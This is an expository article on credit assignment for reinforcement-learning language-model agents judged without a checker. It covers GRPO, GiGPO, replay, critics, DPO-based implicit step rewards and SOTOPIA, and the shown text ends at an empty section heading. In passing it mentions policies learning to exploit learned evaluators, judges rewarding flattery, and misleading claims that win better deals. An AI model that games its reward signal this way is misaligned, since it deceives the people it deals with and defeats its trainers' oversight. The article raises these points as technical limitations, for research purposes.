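# Step-level credit assignment for AI agents when task success cannot be checked

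## The problem: one result, many steps and no way to check success

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each action in a sequence contributed to the final result. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a program acts, receives a reward and changes its behaviour to earn more. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". The problem has become pressing again because developers now train language models as agents, which act over several steps and see the result of each step before taking the next. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work up to July 2026, a mathematics problem takes one step, while a task from SWE-bench,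 a benchmark of software repairs, takes from 20 to more than 100.

Here is a much shorter, invented example. An agent plays a job candidate who has an offer of $85,000 and wants $95,000 without damaging relations with the new employer. Another model plays the recruiter. The agent thanks the recruiter (turn 1), asks how the company arrived at its figure (turn 2), volunteers that it has no other offers (turn 3), cites what similar jobs pay and asks for $98,000 (turn 4), suggests a signing bonus when the recruiter resists (turn 5), and accepts $91,000 plus a bonus of $3,000 (turn 6). A third model reads the transcript and scores the candidate's performance 7 out of 10. We can't tell from this score how much each turn contributed to it.

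Turn 4 seems to deserve the most credit, but it may have worked only because the question in turn 2 revealed that the company follows market surveys. Turn 3 looks like a mistake, though its candour may have made the recruiter more sympathetic. The score is consistent with all of these explanations.

Each of the agent's turns is a step: one complete output between two observations, including any reasoning the agent writes before it speaks. The full sequence of observations and steps is a trajectory. The model in training is the policy, which defines a probability distribution over the next step given everything so far. The 7 is an outcome reward, a single score for a whole trajectory, and it came from a judge, a person or model whose opinion supplies the score. A checker, usually called a verifier in the literature, is a program or known answer that establishes whether the task succeeded.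 A program could read the agreed salary off the transcript, but it could not establish whether this recruiter would have gone to $96,000 or whether the two are still on good terms, which is most of what "went well" means here.

### How group-based training spreads one score over every step

A widely used way to turn outcome rewards into training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The trainer runs the current policy several times on the same task, collects a score for each run, and compares each score with the rest of the group. For run $i$ in a group of $G$ runs with scores $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage is

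$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

An advantage measures how much better something did than a baseline, here the group's average. The training update makes text with a positive advantage more probable and text with a negative advantage less probable, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the update. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that when the reward comes only at the end, GRPO gives every token (the word fragments in which a model writes) of a run the same advantage. Every step of the run therefore gets the same advantage too.

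Suppose four runs of the salary negotiation score 8, 6, 6 and 4. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (Some versions don't divide by the standard deviation, which gives +2, 0, 0 and −2, but the problem is the same.) Suppose also that the agent admitted to having no other offers in the run that scored 8, and that the run would have scored 9 without the admission. The admission still gets +1.41, the same as the turns that raised the score, and the agent becomes more likely to make it next time. If the run that scored 4 contained an excellent question, the update makes that question less likely. The two runs that scored 6 contribute nothing to the update, whatever happened in them. Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, likewise report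 that GRPO can reinforce mistakes in successful trajectories and penalise useful progress in failed ones.

If the admission really lowers the score by a point on average, it will still turn up more often in below-average runs, and over enough groups the updates will make it less likely. But this can take many runs. If scores vary for other reasons as much as they do in this group, it takes about sixteen conversations with the admission and sixteen without before a one-point difference reaches twice its standard error. That figure assumes one habit in a short conversation, with nothing else correlated with it. Longer trajectories make the problem worse, though it is unclear by how much. Zhang at one point estimates that with 100 turns the signal for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task, but elsewhere warns that no universal multiplier exists, because the noise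 also depends on the baseline and on how the actions vary together. The warning seems right, so the estimate is best read as an illustration.

### Three remedies that suit checkable tasks better

The remedy that takes the least extra computation is to compare actions the agent took from the same situation. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called GiGPO. It starts from an ordinary GRPO group, finds environment states that occur more than once, and collects the actions taken from each one. Every action gets a return, which is the reward that followed it, reduced slightly for each step of delay. GiGPO standardises these returns within each collection, much as GRPO standardises scores within a group, and adds the resulting step advantage to the trajectory's advantage.

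GiGPO's example comes from WebShop, a simulated shopping site. In one run the agent sees a page of search results, clicks the second item (wrong), goes back, clicks the first item (right) and succeeds. In another run it reaches the same page, clicks through to the next page and fails. That gives three clicks from one state, and GiGPO ranks the first item above the second and the second above the next page. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, over 65% of states recurred across the group of runs, and the extra computation took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration.

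Conversations provide almost no repeated states to group. The state of a negotiation is everything said so far, so two runs differ from the first freely worded sentence onward. They share only the opening, and grouping there compares whole trajectories, which GRPO already does. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces to GRPO without repeated states. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, give the rarity of overlapping states in open-ended language as a reason to look for a different approach.

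*STAPO* (2026) loosens the match by grouping free-text observations by similarity instead of requiring them to be identical. But a looser match also produces false matches. The recruiter may say roughly "90 is the best I can do" in two runs, but if the agent has admitted in only one of them that it has no alternative, its bargaining position is quite different in each. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) raises this objection even against grouping by repeated states, since the same state summary can stand for different amounts of prior progress.

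In the WebShop example, both item clicks belong to the successful run, so only the discount for delay distinguishes them. That is sensible when the typical mistake is a wasted click, but in a negotiation, a good question at turn 2 is no worse for coming early. Pignatelli and colleagues caution that methods that use recency as a stand-in for cause reward whatever happened shortly before the result.

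A more direct remedy is to replay the task several times from the moment before a step and several times from the moment after it, then compare the average results. Done faithfully, this measures how much the step changed the current policy's prospects. The four negotiations above have 21 points from which to continue (the shared opening, plus five later points in each run). Eight continuations from each would mean 168 additional conversations, most of them partial, and a judge would have to score every one. Feng and colleagues call the equivalent for their tasks prohibitive. Jung and colleagues reduce the number of replays by having a model pick out one promising stretch of a successful trajectory and replaying only from its two ends, but they work with tasks whose success a program can establish, in environments that they can restore to an earlier state.

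A conversation partner is harder to restore. A human recruiter cannot forget turns 3 to 6 and start again from turn 2, but the trainer can roughly reset a simulated recruiter by feeding the earlier transcript back into the model. Zhang points out that re-feeding text is not the same as restoring the model's exact internal state, and recommends repeating nominally identical branches to see how much they differ by chance. With a talkative partner, that difference could easily exceed the effect of one sentence.

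The older remedy is a learned value function, often called a critic, which is a second network that predicts the score to come at each point in the trajectory. Pignatelli and colleagues define the advantage of an action as the expected result after taking it minus the average expected result from that state. If the prediction rises from 5 to 6.5 after a turn, that turn gets positive credit. The critic can learn from a judge's scores, so this method needs no checker, and it doesn't need repeated states or replays either.

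Critics have a mixed record even on tasks where success can be checked. Feng and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO, a standard method that uses a critic. On ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO succeeded in 80.4% of tasks and GRPO in 77.6%, a gap smaller than GRPO's spread over three training runs. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO succeeded in only 54.4% of tasks, compared with 72.8% for GRPO.

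Credit assignment is also harder because conversation partners vary. One recruiter has room in the budget and another has none, but the transcripts look alike until late, so nearly the same history precedes a 9 in one conversation and a 5 in another. This variation is acceptable in principle because a value is an average over such partners, but the critic needs many conversations to learn that average. Meanwhile, its errors directly affect the credit for each step. Jung and colleagues add that learned evaluators can become unreliable as the policy changes during training, and that the policy can learn to exploit them.

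Liu and colleagues propose doing without all three by using implicit step rewards, which are scores for single steps. They get these scores from a model trained only on comparisons between whole trajectories.

### Lateness, opinion and luck

Assigning credit in the negotiation is hard for three reasons, and solving one may not solve the others. The score comes only after six turns, no checker can establish whether it is right, and the recruiter might have answered differently.

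Each of these problems can occur without the others. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, the only problem is delay. A push at move 3 can cause a failure at move 40, but the same pushes always lead to the same position, and it is easy to see whether the boxes are on their targets. With a letter of condolence, the only problem is that success can't be checked. The agent writes the letter in one step, nobody replies, and its quality is a matter of opinion. With a bet on a single spin of roulette, the only problem is luck. The result is immediate and indisputable, but a win is no evidence that the bet was wise.

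Pignatelli and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse delayed rewards with sparse ones. When rewards are delayed, actions may matter all the time but their effects show later. Rewards are sparse when hardly any action changes the result, as can happen in a very random environment. Zhang treats unpredictable responses, long horizons and the lack of intermediate checks as separate challenges. Lacking intermediate checks is also different from lacking a final one. A software task may end in a decisive test even though no one can say whether opening a particular file at step 12 was a good idea, while a negotiation has no checker for either the steps or the result. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, stress that the quality of the steps and the quality of the result are only loosely related in social tasks, where a misleading claim can help to secure a better deal. In mathematics,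 they note, a correct answer usually requires correct steps.

Finer credit assignment addresses the delay in getting a result, and running more conversations averages out the recruiter's moods, but neither corrects a mistaken judge. If the judge overrates flattery, flattering conversations will score higher however many the trainer samples, and even a perfect method of credit assignment will credit the flattering turns.

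### SOTOPIA, where all of this comes together

Much of the research on judged conversations uses *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a test environment for evaluating how well language models handle social situations. Two agents share a scenario, and each receives a character and a private goal. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90, so at least one of them has to fall short. The original set combines 90 scenarios and 40 characters into 450 tasks. The agents take turns to speak, gesture, act or do nothing, and the episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns.

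A good strategy depends on the partner. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an agent has to sell a car for at least $3,400. It might push the price up if the buyer is eager, or argue for the car's worth or threaten to walk away if the offer is low. They also ran the agents at a sampling temperature of 1, which leaves plenty of variety in what a model writes, so the same task can unfold differently every time.

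At the end, a judge scores each agent on seven dimensions. Scores for goal completion, believability and gaining new knowledge run from 0 to 10. Scores for effects on the relationship and on the agent's finances run from −5 to 5. Scores for keeping secrets and obeying social rules run from −10 to 0, because agents are expected to comply and get no bonus for it. *SOTOPIA* used GPT-4 in place of human raters, and its scores agreed with theirs better on some dimensions than on others. Liu and colleagues use the later GPT-4o. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used such scores to train agents, not just to evaluate them.

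The overall score is the plain average of the seven scores. Because their ranges differ, it cannot exceed about 5.7, so it is easy to misread beside a goal score out of 10. Yu and colleagues use goal completion as their primary training signal, and Liu and colleagues report results on it. The 7 in the salary negotiation corresponds to a goal completion score.

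## Theory: how preferences between whole trajectories produce step rewards

In 2023 and 2024, before anyone applied the idea to agents, researchers worked out how to derive rewards from a language model's probabilities for single responses, such as summaries, chat replies and solutions to mathematics problems. The usual way to train a model on human preferences was to train one model to predict which response people would prefer, then use reinforcement learning to train a second model against those predictions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that one model could do both jobs, because its probabilities already imply a score for every response. DPO was designed as a simpler way to train a policy, but the score matters more for credit assignment. The score is a log probability ratio, and the log probability of a long text is a sum over its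 parts, so the score can be split among those parts.

### From a preference to a score

The derivation starts with an assumption about the judge. Suppose every trajectory $\tau$ for a task $x$ has a hidden score $R(\tau)$, and a judge who compares two trajectories usually, but not always, prefers the one with the higher score. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes this precise:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

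Two trajectories with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1.1 gives a 75% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. These scores are in log odds, not on the judge's scale of 0 to 10, so a lead of 1.1 means odds of about three to one. Adding 5 to every score would change no probability, because only the differences matter.

### From a score to a probability, and back

The next ingredient connects scores with probabilities. Take a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the model as it was before training, and look for the policy with the highest average score after a charge for departing from the reference:

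$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[R(\tau)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau\mid x)}\right]$$

The second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on trajectories that the reference rarely produces. The number $\beta$ sets the price. If departures were free, the best policy would produce the highest-scoring trajectory every time. With the charge, the best policy is

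$$\pi^*(\tau\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(\tau)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this is the best policy, substitute it into the objective. For any policy $\pi$, the objective comes to $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first part is the same for every policy and the second is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

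Suppose the reference produces conversations A and B equally often, and A scores 1.1 higher. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy produces A three times as often as B. With $\beta = 0.5$, it produces A nine times as often, and with $\beta = 0.05$, which is a common setting, about 3.5 billion times as often. The judge has a 75% chance of preferring A in all three cases.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) gives the same solution for agent trajectories, with $Z(x)$ as a sum over all of them. The formula assumes the policy can choose any distribution over trajectories, but an agent chooses only its own steps, not the recruiter's replies. The next section addresses this complication.

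Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the probabilities:

$$R(\tau) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(\tau\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Anyone who had the best policy could therefore recover a trajectory's score from how much more probable that policy makes it. The obstacle is $Z(x)$, which for the salary negotiation is a sum over every conversation that could possibly take place. But two trajectories for the same task have the same $Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores. The constant cancels:

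$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(\tau_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_1\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(\tau_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_2\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable model $\pi_\phi$ and adjusts it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, without computing $Z(x)$.

The constants cancel only when both attempts are at the same task. Comparing a salary negotiation with the sale of an antique chair would leave two different constants. Rafailov and colleagues also show that preferences determine the scores only up to an amount shared by all responses to the same prompt. We therefore can't tell which attempt was better from a total of 0.4 on one task and −0.2 on another.

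When the purpose is credit assignment, $\pi_\phi$ only scores the steps of a separate agent and never has to act itself. The penalty for departing from the reference serves only to link scores to probabilities, and Liu and colleagues train their agent without such a penalty. Despite the name "best policy", $\pi_\phi$ may also be poor at the task itself. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained scoring models for mathematics in four ways. The DPO version was the best at picking good solutions out of a batch, but when it had to solve a set of 500 problems itself, its accuracy was 25.8%, compared with 45.2% for the same model before this training.

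### Splitting the score over the steps

A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of the agent's steps and of the environment's responses. The responses have the same probabilities whichever model is acting, so they cancel in the ratio, and Liu and colleagues accordingly leave the environment's text out of their calculation. A logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

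$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(\tau\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau\mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's step at time $t$ and $h_t$ is everything that came before it. Each $r_t$ is an implicit step reward. It is positive if the trained model assigns the step a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it assigns a lower one.

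In this example, $\beta = 1$ and the judge preferred the first of two three-step conversations. Each ratio below is the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred: probability ratio | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 (product) |
| Preferred: step reward | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.41 | 0.41 (sum) |
| Preferred: partial sum | 0.69 | 0 | 0.41 | |
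| Other: probability ratio | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 (product) |
| Other: step reward | −0.69 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 (sum) |
| Other: partial sum | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | |

The difference between the totals is 1.10, so the model predicts that the judge will prefer the first conversation with probability 0.75. (With $\beta = 1$, this can also be calculated as 1.5 divided by the sum of 1.5 and 0.5.) The judge's single opinion about two conversations has produced six numbers. By these numbers, the second step hurt the winning conversation, and everything that went wrong in the losing one came from its opening step.

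At the start of training, $\pi_\phi$ is usually a copy of the reference, so every ratio is 1 and every step reward is zero. The first update raises the log probability of every step in the preferred trajectory and lowers that of every step in the other, all with the same weight, so a single comparison doesn't single out any step. DPO does weight each pair, in proportion to the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong answer about which trajectory is preferred (0.25 in the example). Differences between steps emerge only over many pairs, as they do over many groups in GRPO. Over those pairs, the increases and decreases for a polite greeting roughly balance, while the log probability of a damaging admission is lowered more often than it is raised.

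The evidence is therefore of the same kind. The separate model can add memory, since its weights retain information from earlier groups and other tasks, and a number for each step that the trainer can use directly. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, however, calls the supervision from trajectory-level DPO coarse. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, point out that training constrains only the total reward and leaves its distribution over the steps weakly determined, which the next section examines.

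A step reward also measures change from the reference policy rather than the quality of the step. If the reference policy already takes an excellent step 90% of the time, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.9, so with $\beta = 1$ the reward cannot exceed 0.11. Yuan and colleagues consider this useful in reinforcement learning because it avoids further training on what the model already does well, but it is a drawback when the goal is to identify the best step.

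### What the partial sums mean

So far the split is only arithmetic. Any total splits into parts somehow, and the parts need not mean anything. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, gave these parts an interpretation. They treat each token as an action and show that, for the best policy,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)} = r(h_t, a_t) + V^*(h_{t+1}) - V^*(h_t)$$

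where $r(h_t,a_t)$ is whatever true reward the action earns on the spot and $V^*$ is the value of a situation, meaning the score still to come under the best policy, net of the charge for departing from the reference. If a judge scores only the finished conversation, every action but the last earns nothing on the spot. Its implicit reward is then simply the change in value that it brings about. A critic is supposed to provide the same kind of quantity, but here it comes out of a model that learned only from comparisons.

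Over a whole trajectory, every value except the starting point's appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the starting point's value remains. Two trajectories for the same task share that value, so it cancels when they are compared, as $\beta\log Z(x)$ does. The true rewards and the log ratios therefore predict the same preferences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that log ratios can reproduce the preferences that any assignment of rewards to tokens would produce, as long as the compared responses start from the same prompt and run to the end. They build on an older result in reinforcement learning, that adding a change in value to each reward leaves the best policy the same.

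They also tried this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, somebody who had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers altered a correct summary so that the offer became $250,000 and the job a management position. The implicit rewards changed at the altered words and hardly anywhere else, even though the training had compared only whole summaries. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a handful of examples, which they describe as qualitative. A wrong salary in a short summary is also much easier to locate than a poor question in a negotiation.

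Yuan and colleagues made explicit what the partial sums mean. In the table's preferred conversation, suppose only two second steps were possible after step 1, each with probability 0.5 under the reference policy. The agent's step has a ratio of 0.5, so the trained model would give it a probability of 0.25. The other step would then have a probability of 0.75 and a ratio of 1.5. The average ratio, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities, is 1. This holds at every point of every trajectory because the trained model's probabilities also sum to 1. The product of the ratios was 2.0 after step 1, so the final product also averages 2.0 over all the ways the reference policy might finish the conversation.

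In general, with $\hat R(\tau)$ for the model's total over the whole trajectory,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i = \beta\log\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\big(\hat R(\tau)/\beta\big)\;\middle|\;\text{the first } t \text{ steps}\right]$$

A partial sum is thus a forecast. It summarises the totals that would result if the reference policy took over at that point. A step reward is how much a step changes the forecast. In the table, the forecast for the winner rises to 0.69, falls back to 0 and ends at 0.41.

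The exponential makes the forecast give high totals more weight than a plain average would, especially when $\beta$ is small. Suppose that after one reply the reference policy would go on to write conversations worth 0 or 2 with equal probability, while after another it would always end up with 1.5. The plain averages are 1 and 1.5. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives the first reply a value of 1.43, still below 1.5. With $\beta = 0.05$, the setting that both Yuan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use, its value is 1.97, so it ranks above the second reply. This ranking is reasonable if the agent's later choices determine which ending occurs, since training can teach it to choose better, but it is much harder to defend if the ending depends on the recruiter's mood.

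Yuan and colleagues prove that the forecast always lies between the average and the maximum of the possible totals. It approaches the average as $\beta$ goes to infinity and the maximum as $\beta$ goes to zero. They see this as an advantage over labelling steps by replay. One replay method counts a step as good if any continuation succeeds, which is too generous. Another uses the share of continuations that succeed, which is too harsh when the model is weak and the problem is hard. They suggest that a value in between may reduce both errors.

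An estimate that lies between two biased estimates is not necessarily closer to the truth than either. $\hat R$ is the model's own total, not the judge's true score. The identity holds for any two language models, including two that were never trained on preferences. So it guarantees that the step rewards are consistent with the model's total, but not that the total reflects anything real. Zhang therefore classes such probability ratios as model-relative proxies unless someone has calibrated them against actual continuations or interventions.

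### Two ways to train the scoring model

DPO learns from pairs. Yuan and colleagues observed that nothing in their identity depends on this, and that any training method will do as long as it expresses the score as a log ratio. Their main alternative is cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, which takes one trajectory at a time with an outcome score $y$:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat R(\tau^+) - \hat R(\tau^-)\big)$$

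$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\,y\log\sigma\big(\hat R(\tau)\big) - (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(\hat R(\tau))\big)$$

For the two conversations in the table, the pairwise loss depends only on the gap of 1.10 between their totals, which gives a prediction of 0.75. Cross-entropy converts each total into a probability of success, 0.60 for the winner and 0.33 for the other, and compares it with that conversation's outcome.

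The pairwise loss needs at least two attempts at the same task and a judgment of which was better. Cross-entropy can use a single attempt, but somebody has to score it on an absolute scale. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, which used about 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, the pairwise version did slightly better. Averaged over three models that generated solutions, the scoring model picked a correct solution 50.4% of the time with the pairwise loss and 48.4% with cross-entropy. The pairwise version did worse with only two solutions per problem, partly because both were often right or both wrong, which left no pair to train on. Cross-entropy improved the generating models even with one solution per problem.

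Both needed far less computation than labelling steps by replay. With ten steps and eight continuations from each, replay requires 80 additional solutions per problem. In the reported comparison, it used about 39 times as much total computation as cross-entropy.

When a judge replaces the checker, the choice depends on how much of the judge's scale to trust. The four salary negotiations scored 8, 6, 6 and 4. Ranking them gives five usable pairs, since the two sixes tie. Liu and colleagues count a conversation as positive only if its goal score is above 6, which leaves three pairs and drops the two in which a 6 beats the 4. Neither method uses the size of the gap, so 8 against 4 counts the same as 8 against 6.

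Cross-entropy could use all four conversations, with targets of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. One reason Liu and colleagues give for using pairs is that cross-entropy, as the earlier method PRIME applies it, works only for tasks with two possible outcomes. But the formula accepts fractions, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, train on outcome scores anywhere between 0 and 1. The difficulty is more that a target of 0.8 treats the judge's 8 as an 80% chance of success, which the judge was not asked to estimate. Adding a point to every score would change all four targets without changing the rankings.

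Cross-entropy also loses the cancelling, so its totals have to express how easy the task is as well as how good the attempt was. Their room to do both is limited because the probability ratios must average 1 under the reference policy. On an easy task where every attempt succeeds, the loss pushes every total up, but the ratios can't all rise. In practice the model can make the attempts it has seen more likely at the expense of those it hasn't, which lowers the loss but teaches the model little about quality. The pairwise loss provides no training signal on such a task, because there is no failed attempt to compare with a successful one.

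### Tokens or whole steps

The 2024 papers assign credit to different units. Yuan and colleagues score each step of a mathematical solution, though they note that their result also holds for tokens, while Rafailov and colleagues treat each token as a separate action. In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) write the Bradley-Terry score as a sum of token rewards, take those rewards from a DPO model, and use them for reinforcement learning on single responses. Liu and colleagues assign credit to the agent's whole step, including its reasoning, and refer to *DPO Meets PPO* for the proof.

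Choosing between steps and tokens makes no difference when training the scoring model, because a step's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. The trajectory's total, and therefore the loss, is the same either way. The choice matters afterwards, when the trainer decides which pieces of text get their own reward and standardises those rewards before updating the agent.

The main argument for rewarding whole steps instead of individual tokens is that it reduces noise relative to the signal. If a step has 50 tokens and each token's reward contains an independent error, the errors partly cancel when the rewards are added. The total error grows about sevenfold, while any consistent signal grows fiftyfold. Wang and colleagues saw something like this in a simulated mathematics tutorial, where the scoring model identified the most important turn within about 20 updates while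 the rewards for words such as "with" and "please" were still fluctuating arbitrarily. When Liu and colleagues switched from step to token rewards, success on the WebShop shopping task fell from 89.1% to 82.0%, though they ran each version only once.

Summing over tokens lets small preferences accumulate in long steps. If the trained model assigns each of 200 tokens a probability just 1% higher than the reference does, the probability ratio for the step is 7.3. A rambling turn in a style that the scoring model slightly favours could therefore earn more than a short, decisive one. A small $\beta$ doesn't help, because it shrinks both rewards by the same factor.

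A whole step can also be too coarse a unit for assigning credit. At turn 4 of the salary negotiation, the agent cited what similar jobs pay and asked for $98,000. If the evidence was persuasive but the figure was too high, a single reward for the turn can't separately credit the evidence and penalize the figure.

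## Theory: when the step rewards are correct and when they are not

Liu and colleagues prove that once the scoring model in their method, iStar, has reached its optimum, the difference between two trajectories' summed step rewards gives the probability that the judge prefers one to the other. They present the training objective as guaranteed to produce a step-wise reward function, but the proof concerns only the sums. It doesn't establish that any single step has received its proper share of the reward.

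Take the preferred conversation from the table in the previous section. Its probability ratios were 2.0, 0.5 and 1.5. Now suppose an alternative scoring model gives it ratios of 1.5, 1 and 1, which have the same product, and agrees with the original model about the other conversation. With $\beta = 1$, the step rewards are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum | Probability of the judge's choice |
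|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Alternative model | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The judge's verdict fits both models equally well. In the original model, step 2 was a mistake that step 3 partly repaired, while in the alternative, step 1 did all the good and the other steps made no difference.

### When the division is right

Enough further comparisons can show which of the two models is wrong. Suppose, as in the previous section, that the agent had just one other option at step 2 and that the reference policy takes each option half the time. The ratios must average 1, so the other option has a ratio of 1.5 in the original model and 1 in the alternative. For a conversation that takes this option and ends with a third step whose ratio is 1, the product of the ratios is 3.0 in the original model and 1.5 in the alternative. The original model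 predicts that the judge will prefer this conversation to the earlier winner two-thirds of the time, while the alternative predicts an even split.

This works in general under three assumptions. Transitions are deterministic, meaning that the environment always responds in the same way to the same history, so the agent's steps alone determine the trajectory. The comparisons cover every trajectory that the reference policy might produce, often enough to reveal how probable each preference is. And those probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model for some score $R$. The preferences then determine $R$ up to a constant $c$ that all trajectories for the task share, and a scoring model that reproduces them must satisfy

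$$\pi_\phi(\tau\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau\mid x)\,\exp\!\big((R(\tau)-c)/\beta\big)$$

Probabilities have to sum to 1, and only one value of $c$ achieves that. So the preferences fix the probability of every trajectory. They also fix the probability of every step, because it equals the total probability of the trajectories that begin with the history and that step, divided by the total for those that begin with the history. That leaves only one possible division:

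$$r_t = V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t), \qquad V(h) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\big(R(\tau)/\beta\big)\;\middle|\;h\right]$$

Each step's reward is the change in value it causes, where the value of a finished conversation is its score. This division into step rewards is unique only for a given $\beta$ and reference policy, because $V$ depends on both.

### What comparisons of whole trajectories leave open

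The uniqueness comes from expressing rewards as ratios of probabilities. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that preferences alone don't make the reward unique. They worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data, for tasks with finitely many states and a judge who errs as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

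If the judge compares fragments of any length, including single steps and empty fragments, the preferences determine the reward of every possible step. Comparing a step with an empty fragment reveals that step's reward directly. If the judge compares only whole trajectories, many different step rewards fit the same preferences. One can assign any number $\Phi(h)$ to each situation, provided that all starting points share one value and all end points share one value, and add $\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t)$ to each step's reward. This operation, called potential shaping, changes every trajectory's total reward by the same constant, so no preference changes. The two rows of the table above differ in this way, with $\Phi$ at about −0.29 after step 1, 0.41 after step 2, and zero at the start and the end.

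Requiring the ratios to average 1 selects one of these reward functions, but it may not be the one the judge used. If the judge deducts a point for rudeness at turn 3, the implicit reward for that turn is the deduction plus the change in value, and whole-trajectory comparisons can't separate the two.

The ambiguity is harmless for an agent that maximises the sum of its step rewards, because potential shaping leaves the best policy the same. iStar instead standardises the step rewards across the group and uses each one directly as that step's advantage, which it adds to the trajectory's advantage. This is reasonable if the step rewards are changes in value, since a change in value already accounts for what is likely to follow. If the scoring model has learned another way of dividing the reward among the steps that fits the same preferences, the agent gets different updates, and in the example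 it would not be penalised for a blunder at step 2.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give another reason to reward changes in value instead of levels. They prove that using any policy's advantage function as the step reward leads to the same best policy as the true reward. They also construct a task where this fails for the Q-function (the expected result after taking a step). When total rewards run from 0 to 1, the policy that maximises the Q-function reward scores at least 1/3 below the best policy. An agent rewarded for the level of its expected result is credited again for the same good position at every step it stays there.

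Skalse and colleagues also show that a judge who makes mistakes can reveal more about the rewards than one who never does. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often the judge picks the worse of two trajectories shows how far apart they are in total reward. A judge who always picks the better one reveals only their order, which leaves at least the scale of the rewards undetermined and isn't enough to find the best policy when the environment has randomness.

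Many training labels contain only this kind of information. In SOTOPIA, iStar uses a cut-off at a goal score of 6, so the same pair of scores always gets the same label. The DPO loss can then keep falling as the gap between the two reward totals widens, so the size of the step rewards depends partly on when training stops.

### A partner who might have said no

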